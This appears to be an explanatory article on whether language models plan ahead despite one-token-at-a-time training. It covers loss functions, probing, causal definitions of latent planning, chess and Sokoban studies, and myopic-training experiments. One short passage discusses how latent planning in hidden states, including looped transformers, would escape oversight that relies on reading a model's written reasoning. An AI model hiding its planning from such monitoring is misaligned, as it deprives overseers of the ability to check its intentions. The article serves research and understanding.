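# Evaluating multi-step planning in sequence models trained one token at a time

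## How sequence models are trained, and what a planning problem is

A sequence model is a computer program that takes in a series of symbols and predicts the next one. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the best-known kind. Planning means choosing a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal, and choosing the first action often requires considering later ones. Researchers have disagreed about how far sequence models can plan, partly because of how developers train them. Most of the training consists of predicting one symbol at a time, which does not measure whether a whole plan works.

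The best models nevertheless write working plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) reports valid plans of several hundred steps. This result doesn't show how the models arrive at a plan, or whether training them only to predict the next symbol would have been enough. To find out, researchers analyse what the training rewards, read and alter the numbers inside a model, check complete plans with software, and measure how long a task a model can finish.

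### Tokens and the probability of a sequence

Researchers call the symbols tokens. In text, a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed list of tokens called its vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for the five larger models and 64,256 for the smallest. A smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so the number of tokens in a written plan depends on the model as well as the plan.

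Tokens need not be text. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess games using a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Four tokens represented each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as castling or checkmate. The models were not given the board position, but any legal sequence of moves from the start of a game determines where every piece is, so the input contained enough information to work out the position.

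Given the tokens so far, a sequence model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole sequence:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to "load" as the first token, 0.8 to "drive" after "load", and 0.9 to "unload" after "load drive". The sequence "load drive unload" then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

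This equation is the chain rule of probability, and Chen (2026) notes in *How Generative Models Generate* that it holds for any joint distribution. A perfect planner's outputs also follow some distribution, so next-token probabilities can reproduce that distribution exactly. Writing one token at a time therefore does not rule out planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept this argument in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, but point out that it concerns what a powerful enough model could represent and does not establish whether training would find the right probabilities.

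### A loss with one term for each position

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its weights, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. In next-token training the loss on a sequence is a sum with one term for each position:

Loss = −log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term is small when the model gave the correct token a high probability and large when it did not. With natural logarithms, a correct token at probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. The three-token sequence above has a loss of 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Developers average this loss over a large amount of text. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training round.

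The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total is also the negative logarithm of 0.36, the probability of the complete sequence. The loss therefore covers the whole sequence, but it measures only how probable the model made the recorded text. If that text is a plan, the loss does not depend on whether the plan reaches its goal.

### Teacher forcing, and how generation differs

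During next-token training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If a model would have started the delivery plan with "drive" instead of "load", training penalises that first prediction but still supplies "load" when the model predicts the second token, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

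Training this way is fast because the correct tokens are all available beforehand, so the model can predict the tokens at every position in parallel. A mask stops each position from using the tokens after it. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) contrasts this parallel training with generation, which needs a separate pass through the network for each new token.

During generation, the model samples a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats, so any mistake becomes part of the input for later predictions. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) formalizes the difference between training and generation as two losses. The training loss scores the prediction of every token given the correct preceding tokens. The end-to-end loss lets the model run on its own output and scores only the last token, which is the final answer. A model with a low training loss can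 still have a high end-to-end loss.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that debates about next-token prediction often confuse errors made during generation with failures of training. If a model has learned good next-token probabilities but makes mistakes while generating, other software might fix the mistakes, for instance by checking each step and going back after an error. The problem is worse if teacher forcing never produced good probabilities, which they show can happen on some tasks that require looking ahead.

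### Hidden states

Nearly all leading models use a network design called the transformer, which processes tokens in a stack of layers. At each position in the text, each layer computes a vector, or long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has 64 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 5,120 numbers. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the length used in its main round of training, it computes more than half a million hidden states. Each layer uses an operation called attention to combine information from the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's hidden state. During this computation, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, never back down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a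 result from a high layer can reach the low layers again only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model therefore has to write intermediate results into the text.

### What a planning problem is

Computer scientists who work on automated planning use a stricter definition of planning than the everyday one, which is too loose to test. They usually write planning problems in a formal language called the Planning Domain Definition Language. A planning problem has an initial state, a set of actions, and a goal. The initial state lists the facts that hold at the start, and the goal lists facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can be taken) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's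 preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds after the last one.

Corrêa and colleagues illustrate the idea with a delivery from Paris to London. In one version, a truck and a package start in Paris, a road connects the two cities, and the goal is for the package to be in London. There are three kinds of action. Loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same city, driving requires a road from the truck's current city to the next, and unloading requires the package to be in the truck.

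| Action | Facts it requires | Truck afterwards | Package afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | in Paris | in Paris |
| Load the package | truck and package both in Paris | in Paris | in the truck |
| Drive to London | truck in Paris, road to London | in London | in the truck |
| Unload the package | package in the truck | in London | in London |

A plan validator is a program that works down such a table, keeping a list of the current facts, checking each action's preconditions, applying its effects, and comparing the final list with the goal. Corrêa and colleagues used a standard one called VAL. Given "drive, load, unload", a validator stops at the second action, because the truck is in London by then and the package is still in Paris. Given "load, drive", it finds both actions legal but rejects the plan, because the package never leaves the truck. It would accept a wasteful plan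 that loads, unloads and reloads the package before setting off. Corrêa and colleagues count any valid plan as a success, as is usual in satisficing planning. Optimal planning requires a shortest plan and is harder.

The example needs little foresight. If there were two packages in Paris, the truck could hold only one, and the goal were to get a particular one to London, the right first action would depend on the goal. Real test problems are far larger. In the benchmark that Corrêa and colleagues built, some problems involve stacking up to 477 blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

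Checking plans with a validator shows that loss is an imperfect measure of planning success. Suppose the truck has room for both packages and both must go to London. A validator accepts them loaded in either order, but the training text records only one. A model that strongly prefers the other order has a high loss at the token where the two plans first differ. A model can also have a very low loss and still fail. Suppose a recorded plan has 100 tokens, and a model is almost certain of 99 of them but gives the remaining one a probability of 0.4, with 0.6 on an illegal action. Its average loss per token is below 0.01, but if it always writes its most likely token, it will produce a plan that does not work.

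### Where planning could take place

A validator checks only the answer. If a model replies with "load, drive, unload", the plan is valid whether the model weighed alternatives or reproduced a delivery plan that was common in its training text.

Planning can also happen in written reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models now write before they answer. OpenAI calls this text an "internal" chain of thought, which can mislead because the text consists of tokens like any other output. In the delivery example, a model might write that leaving at once would leave the package behind, and therefore put loading first. The chess models of Shen and colleagues learned to do something similar without words, writing out several possible continuations of the game as a branching tree before choosing a move. A reader can follow the written steps, but they may omit some of what influenced the choice.

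The remaining possibility is latent planning, in which the model plans in its hidden states without writing the plan as text. While producing "load", a model might already represent the later unloading in London, and that representation might affect the choice of "load", but nothing in the output would reveal it. In a standard transformer, the fixed number of layers limits how much of this planning can happen between one token and the next. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, describes looped transformers, which send the output of a block of layers back through the same block several times before producing a token. OpenAI uses the method in part of GPT-6 Astra, a leading model released in September 2026, and says it has limited that use so that the reasoning stays legible.

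The difference matters for oversight because people supervise AI systems partly by reading what the systems write, and a transcript doesn't show a plan that the model never wrote down. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist reports that the company is becoming less able to rely on such reading, partly because its models have become much smarter even without written reasoning (Pachocki, 2026).

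### Outcome training

A model trained only to predict the next token, called a base model, does little besides continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of Italy. It may reply with more quiz questions, since one quiz question usually follows another in its training data. Developers therefore train it further. They commonly start by fine-tuning it on examples of good responses, still using a loss with one term per token. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Outcome training is reinforcement learning that rewards a complete answer for being right.

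The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues used both kinds of training. Next-token training used records of human games, with a loss term for every token of every move. The later reinforcement learning used puzzles with a known solution, and the model received a reward of 1 if all its moves matched the solution and 0 otherwise. A model that got two moves out of three right therefore received no reward, although those two moves would have lowered its next-token loss. During reinforcement learning, the model also had to continue from its own earlier moves instead of the recorded moves it was given under teacher forcing.

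The leading models of 2026 receive outcome training after next-token training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, describes reinforcement learning on general tasks, coding tasks, and agentic tasks, in which the model acts over many steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives less detail about the method, but also describes further training after the next-token stage and examines the model's behaviour in reinforcement-learning environments. A planning score from any of these models therefore does not show what next-token training alone produces.

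Comparing successive models does not get around this. Corrêa and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20 of their 360 problems and GPT-5 solved 205. They think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause, which seems plausible, but the two models probably differ in other ways too. It is better to compare copies of a single model saved before and after outcome training, and the K2-Horizon developers have published copies from every stage. Even then, the earlier copy is an imperfect control. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon training text are synthetic (produced by automated pipelines), and the collection includes material on reasoning, planning and games. Records of AI agents at work are added later, while the model is still being trained to predict the next token. If models that had already been through outcome training produced some of this material, a base model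 that learns to predict it may pick up part of what outcome training taught them.

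## What would count as planning inside a model

Researchers who look for latent planning have to start by defining it, because although a plan validator can check whether a plan works, no program can determine whether a model planned. They disagree about how demanding the definition should be.

### Decoding a later token

On the weakest definition, a model plans if someone can tell from its hidden states what it will write later. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given property from hidden states. If a probe can predict "unload" while the model is still producing "load", the hidden states already contain information about the later action.

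Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject this definition with a counterexample. A model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need to plan, because it only has to add two to the last number. Yet a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the hidden state at "2", since they follow from the 2. The model need not have represented those later numbers at that point.

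Probes can also detect information that a model holds but never uses. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tests, probes on some models predicted fairly well which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story. But copying in hidden states from a different story made the models switch to that story's animal less than 10% of the time.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by what a representation causes. The model must internally represent a token or concept that it has not yet written. This representation must both cause the model to produce that token later than the next position (forward planning) and cause it to write a context that licenses the token, meaning words that the token fits (backward planning). In an earlier version of the work, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, they called the definition stringent.

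Their example of a case that fails is "The capital of Texas is Austin". When a model processes "Texas", its hidden states may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. But the word between them is "is", which a model can predict without knowing the capital of Texas. Backward planning would require the early "Austin" to have helped produce "is", which is unlikely. Working out "Austin" so early would be pre-caching, which means computing something at one position that is useful only at later positions.

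A model might continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun the model has not written yet. If a representation of "accountant" leads the model to write "an", the example meets both conditions, although the plan is only two tokens long.

A causal definition can still mislead an experimenter, as the counting model shows. Suppose someone replaces the hidden state at "2" with one for "3". The model would probably print 5 and then 7 instead of 4 and then 6. The experimenter has altered a representation of the present number, not of the 6, but the result looks like forward and backward planning because the change affects both a later token and the token before it. One check is to make the same change and then put the original "4" back into the text. A model that adds two to the last number will still print 6, because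 the early state could only affect the 6 through the 4.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms a little differently. For them, forward planning means creating early representations that encode properties of a goal token, such as the sound it must rhyme with. Backward planning means using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They save the stricter requirements for successful planning, in which the representations must help to cause the goal token and the tokens in between must make it more likely. One way to write that last requirement is:

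P(goal | tokens the model chose) > P(goal | tokens it would have chosen without that goal)

In one example, a model completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When researchers steered it towards words ending in "-ight" by adding a vector to a hidden state at the end of the first line, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" make "light" a likely ending even for someone who has not seen the first line.

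A change in probability is easier to measure than licensing, which Hanna and Ameisen admit is hard to quantify. The definitions of Maar and colleagues also allow for failed plans, such as when a model aims at a rhyme but writes words that do not lead to it. But the probability requirement alone is too easy to meet. "0, 2, 4" makes 6 very likely, even though the counting model did no planning. Showing planning also requires evidence that a representation of the goal affected the choice of the earlier tokens.

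Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) give a third causal definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a feature (a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to some concept) that promotes a particular future token. They subtract the feature and let the model write again. They count the model as planning if this changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the future token, and removes the future token from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before its token appears, they call the behaviour improvisation.

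These criteria classify some short examples differently. "Austin" fails, as it does for Hanna and Ameisen, because "is" stays the same. But on a literal reading "an accountant" fails too, because there is no token between the two words that could change. I don't think it matters much which classification is right, but the disagreement means that counts of planning from different papers are not comparable.

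Nainani and colleagues also have a "can't say" category. They use it when subtracting the feature turns the output into nonsense. They also use it when the future token already appears in the prompt, because the model may be attending to the prompt. Formal planning problems nearly always fall into this category. For example, the prompt for the delivery problem names the package, the truck and London, so it already contains most tokens of the plan.

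### Whether planning requires comparing alternatives

None of these definitions requires a model to weigh one plan against another. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, closer to how neuroscientists use the word "planning". It requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to guide its actions.

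They applied this definition to a network trained by reinforcement learning, not next-token prediction, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. They used probes to read from the network's hidden states the direction in which it would push a box off each square, and together these directions formed a route. In one level, the route first followed an appealing path that was blocked, and the network then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Altering the representations also changed what the network did. Their definition does not strictly require two plans, since an agent could evaluate a single plan and accept it, but seeing a network drop a bad plan is good evidence that it evaluates plans.

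Research on chess distinguishes following one line of play from comparing several. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the search the program normally uses. On hard puzzles that the network solved, a probe could read the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, and disturbing the hidden states on that move's square made the network much less likely to find the right first move. They called this look-ahead, but did not test whether the network compared different lines, which they said one might call search.

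Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question in the same network. When he disturbed the squares that mattered to one winning line, the network often switched to the other, as expected if it had represented both. He also found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the evidence was weak at that distance. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess-playing network, so look-ahead need not decide the move.

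It seems better to treat comparing options as an additional ability than as part of what planning means. A driver who thinks through a trip to London before setting off has planned it, even if only one road leads there. But if the definition leaves out comparison and evaluation, planning is hard to distinguish from memory.

### Memory, habit and imitation

Suppose a model has memorized the plan "load, drive, unload" from seeing it often. A probe could read "unload" from the start, so the plan passes the decoding test. Under the causal definitions, the result depends on how the model recalls the plan. If each word triggers the next, no representation of "unload" affects the choice of "load", and the model is not planning under these definitions. But if the model recalls the whole phrase as a unit, disturbing one representation could change every word, much as if there had been a plan.

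Hanna and Ameisen consider the objection that "an accountant", their own example, might work like one long word. They answer that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left". A stored unit is much less plausible there, which weakens the objection but does not remove it.

Another approach is to change the problem so that a memorised answer no longer helps. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) gave models problems from Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems. When they replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones, it solved 26. Renaming makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, so they suggested that the models were retrieving approximate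 plans. The drop shows that GPT-4 depended on familiar names, though it might have needed them to understand the actions rather than to recall a plan. GPT-4 is long out of date, and its scores are no guide to the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested in 2026.

A habit is harder to classify than a memory because it works on new problems. In Blocksworld, one habit that always works is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. If the start is a tower of ten blocks and the goal is the same tower with its top block on the table, the shortest plan is one move. The habit takes 17 moves, nine to unstack the tower and eight to rebuild it, and a validator accepts both plans. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) avoid Blocksworld in *The Depth Ceiling* for a similar reason, noting that shallow heuristics can score fairly well on it.

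While the model is unstacking, its actions do not depend on the goal, so it is not planning backward. While it is building, it only needs to look up which block comes next. Changing the goal and checking whether the first few moves change would reveal this strategy, as would asking for a shortest plan.

Psychologists make a similar distinction. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a habitual system, which stores the value of each action, and a planning system, which works out values from a model of the environment. The habitual system takes less computation but is inflexible, while the planning system adapts quickly when the environment changes. The Blocksworld habit works for any starting position and any goal, but it would fail if the table had room for only three blocks. A planner whose model included the new limit could search for another solution.

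The definitions differ most on whether to count a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) learned from an expert's searches. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games. They trained a transformer to predict these estimates and had it play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast games against people and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles. Memory cannot explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

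Ruoss and colleagues write that their policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead". It chooses each move from scratch. In one game it could force checkmate in three moves or in five. Both options fell into its highest category for the chance of winning, and it chose the slower one. Nothing ensured that it would continue with that line on the next turn, so a policy like this can keep switching between winning plans until the game is drawn.

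That describes how the policy chooses between moves, but not what happens inside the network while it evaluates one. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network is similar in design and strength to Leela's, so it may have learned to look ahead internally. The version of Leela they studied had itself learned from an earlier model's searches. A network that copies a searching expert may therefore learn either a table of good judgements or a compressed version of the search, and we can find out which only by examining its hidden states.

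### The constant-time argument

Kambhampati and colleagues also have a more general argument, which would rule out latent planning without any experiment. They write that a system that takes constant time to produce a token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is.
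2. Some questions need an amount of reasoning that nobody can bound in advance.
3. A system that answers such questions by reasoning must take longer over the harder ones.
4. A model that answers in one token does not take longer, so it must get its answers some other way.

One example is the problem of deciding whether a theorem follows from a given set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, which means a program can confirm every theorem that follows, but any such program will run forever on some that do not. A language model answers equally quickly whether or not the theorem follows.

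The first premise is nearly right. The computation for a token grows with the length of the text, because attention has more positions to cover, but in a standard transformer two texts of equal length take the same amount of computation even if one contains a much harder problem. The second premise is weaker for planning than for logic. A planning problem with n facts, each true or false, has at most 2ⁿ states, so a program could in principle check them all. But 100 facts allow up to about 10³⁰ states, and computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method that works on every problem, so no fixed amount of computation is likely to be enough for all of them.

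A system with a fixed limit on computation cannot solve every problem, but the limit does not stop it from reasoning about the problems that fit within it. For example, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each move it evaluated, whatever the position. It still searched, though it could not guarantee the right answer.

Maar and colleagues make a similar reply about language models. People also have limited capacities for planning, but they plan ahead when they speak, and a model could do some simple, heuristic planning of the same kind. Finding a rhyme for the next line takes little planning capacity, and the chess network's 15 layers are likewise enough for some look-ahead.

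The other reply is that a model can write many tokens before it answers. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it goes through its layers about 1,000 times, and it can write more when the problem is harder. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and objected that prompting or training a model to work step by step changes the original prompt or training. They had also found that such prompting improved planning little. Their objection was stronger in 2024, when people often supplied the pattern of steps. The leading models of 2026 write their own reasoning and vary its length, so the time they take to answer is not constant. However, this reply supports only the case for planning in written reasoning, not the case for latent planning.

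Xu and colleagues tested latent planning on path-star graphs, in which branches of equal length lead out from a centre and only one ends at the goal. Models had to name the first step towards the goal immediately, without writing anything else. Small transformers trained from scratch learned to do this when it took up to three steps of latent planning, and the larger models they fine-tuned reached five. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026 that they could only prompt with examples, reached seven. Models that had learned to solve five-step problems could sometimes solve eight-step ones. When models could write out the path backwards from the goal, they solved problems with 20 steps, the most the researchers tried, after only 20 training updates.

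These results fit a modest version of the constant-time argument, in which latent planning is possible but limited. They do not show where the limit is. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers managed at least 15 latent steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. The lower figures therefore partly reflect how hard the method is to discover when training rewards only the final answer. Pachocki's remarks about OpenAI's newer models suggest those models may also do better.

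### What each kind of evidence can establish

Most evidence about the strongest models concerns what they write or which tasks they complete, since few outsiders can examine their hidden states. This evidence shares a weakness with research on animal behaviour. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* notes that behaviour consistent with planning can often come from other strategies, such as repeating whatever the animal did before in the same situation.

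Time horizon also isn't a direct measure of planning. It is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model might finish a four-hour task by taking one sensible step at a time and fixing its mistakes, while a chess puzzle that takes a person one minute can depend on a move several turns away.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
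|---|---|---|
| Decoding: a probe reads a later token or move from hidden states | Information that predicts the later step is present early | That the model uses the information, or represents the later step itself |
| Intervention: researchers alter a hidden state and the output changes | That the state affects the later token and, if the tokens before it also change to suit it, that the model planned backward | That the model compared alternatives, or plans in the same way on other tasks |
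| Valid plans: a validator accepts the model's answers | That the model can solve problems of this kind and size | Whether the plans came from latent planning, written reasoning, memory or a habit |
| Task length: the model finishes tasks that take people a given time | How much work the model can complete at a given success rate | How far ahead it planned at any point |

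## Why a loss on each token can still reward preparing for later ones

The next-token loss has a separate term for each position, but a model's later predictions also depend on its earlier computation. When the model predicts a token late in a text, attention lets it use hidden states that it computed at earlier positions, and the prediction depends partly on how useful those states are. Training therefore adjusts the earlier computation to reduce the losses on later tokens, as well as the loss on the very next one.

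### How early computation affects later losses

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights using the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) split the gradient into parts by the position where the model applies the weights and the position where the loss occurs.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. Suppose for a moment that it had a separate copy for each one, θ₁ at position 1, θ₂ at position 2, and so on. Let ℓⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Attention only looks back, so a change to θᵢ can affect ℓᵢ and any later loss term, but no earlier one. The gradient for that copy is therefore:

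∇θᵢ ℓ = ∇θᵢ ℓᵢ + ∇θᵢ ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ∇θᵢ ℓₙ

In reality the copies are all the same weights θ, so the chain rule of calculus says to add up these gradients over all positions:

∇θ ℓ = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ Σⱼ₌ᵢⁿ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

With three positions, the double sum has six terms:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at position 1 | own prediction | later prediction | later prediction |
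| Weights at position 2 | no effect | own prediction | later prediction |
| Weights at position 3 | no effect | no effect | own prediction |

The diagonal terms, where j equals i, improve each position's own prediction. The terms where j is later than i reward computation at position i that helps the prediction at position j. In the plan "load, drive, unload", the hidden state at "load" helps the model predict "drive", but the model can also use it when predicting "unload". Training can therefore reward the model for recording at "load" that the package is now in the truck, even if that doesn't help it predict "drive". Teacher forcing does not prevent this, because it fixes the earlier tokens but not their hidden states.

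A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms on the diagonal and 2,016 off it, but these counts are a poor guide to which terms matter more. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient at successive stages of training Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million weights. The diagonal part was consistently larger than the off-diagonal part, so immediate predictions dominated the training.

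Predicting the next token and preparing for later ones also compete, since one hidden state has to serve both. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer that takes an extra step after each token. It makes its prediction at the extra step, while distant later positions can read only the hidden states from the ordinary steps. This lowered the loss at all five sizes they tried, by 0.042 for a model with 53 million weights and by 0.068 for one with 1.7 billion. However, a control model that had the extra step but did not separate the two roles got part of this improvement. Separation itself lowered the loss by about 0.02 at each size, so the competition seems to be real but to have a fairly small effect on the loss.

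### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for why early hidden states help with later predictions. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes something early that is useful only later. The second, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the information that best serves the present prediction also happens to help later ones. For example, a model that works out that a subject is plural in order to predict "are" can use the same information a few words later to predict "they".

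"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" uses myopic training to distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. Myopic training drops every term of the double sum in which the position of the loss, j, is later than the position of the computation, i. The model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training treats them as constants, so no gradient from a later loss reaches the computation that produced them. A myopic model can therefore learn features that help predict the current token and also happen to help with later ones (breadcrumbs), but training does not reward it for computing features that help only with later tokens (pre-caching).

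More exactly, weights θ̃ are myopic if no other weights θ would give a lower value of

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

where the model uses θ at position i and keeps θ̃ at all earlier positions. The myopia gap is the cost of this restriction:

Myopia gap = lowest loss of any myopic model − lowest loss of any model

The gap cannot be negative. Researchers estimate it by training the same network twice, once normally and once myopically, and comparing the losses. Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training produces a myopic model, but only under assumptions such as convexity (roughly, that the loss is bowl-shaped), which real networks do not satisfy. The estimated gap may therefore also reflect differences in how well the two training runs went.

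### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues then built a task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ, drawn from a normal distribution, and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The target is:

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1

The model never needs sin(10xₙ) at position n, where the target is either xₙ or a sum of earlier sines, but it may need that value at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can solve the task by computing one sine per position in its first layer and adding up the previous ten in its second. Without this pre-caching, the second layer has to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines, which is much harder for a small network.

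They trained two-layer models on 30 million sequences for each value of p. The losses below measure the error in the predicted number, divided by p so the rows are comparable. A model that answered zero whenever the target was the sum of sines, and was otherwise perfect, would have a loss of 1.26.

| Probability p that the target is the sum | Chance that a given sine is ever needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
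|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little or no better than answering zero. The ordinary models did far better, even at p = 0.01, where they would never use about 90% of the sines they prepared. Probes supported the explanation. In the ordinary models, the hidden state after the first layer contained the sine of the current input but not of earlier ones, and after the second layer it contained the earlier ones too. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because they were linear and xₙ has almost no linear relationship with sin(10xₙ).

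*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports the same kind of failure on a task with tokens. The first half of each sequence was random, and the second half consisted of whichever tokens had most often followed the letter A in the first half. A model can solve this task by marking, at each position in the random half, whether the previous token was an A. The mark does not help predict the next random token, and myopic models did not learn the task.

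### Multiplication and ordinary text

Multiplication is a less artificial test. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, and counted an answer as right only if every digit was correct. Ordinary and myopic training both worked on short numbers. When the task was to multiply a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

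Wu and colleagues also padded the inputs with zeros, which contain no information but give the model more positions at which to compute. With numbers of up to five digits, ordinary models did better when the inputs were padded to ten digits instead of five, reaching 99% on the longest numbers. Myopic models fell from 39% to 5%. Their training did not reward them for using the extra positions, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input made it harder for attention to locate the relevant digits.

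The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. They trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Supplied with the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| Unable to read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the ordinary model gave the correct token a probability about 13% higher, on (geometric) average, than the myopic model did. Reading earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit. The third model in the table could be devoted to the present prediction because a separate, frozen model had done the preparation. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that preparing for later tokens in ordinary training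 reduces present accuracy only slightly.

Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. The two results are hard to compare, partly because the methods differ. In Wu and colleagues' method, a later loss can still train the weights that extract information from earlier hidden states. Rofin and colleagues block this too, so their myopic models lose some ability to learn how to use breadcrumbs, which probably explains part of the larger gap. They also found that probes for grammatical features, such as parts of speech, worked about equally well on both kinds of model, but that pre-caching contributed to a feature that tracked how far into a story the text was.

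Model size seems to matter too. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights on 10 million passages each, and the gap grew with size from the 70-million-weight model upwards. They concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion weights. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 comparison because the models had already been through ordinary training, so the myopic versions had to adapt to losing a signal used in that training. The gap may have grown with size only because larger models had more adapting left to do when the experiment ended.

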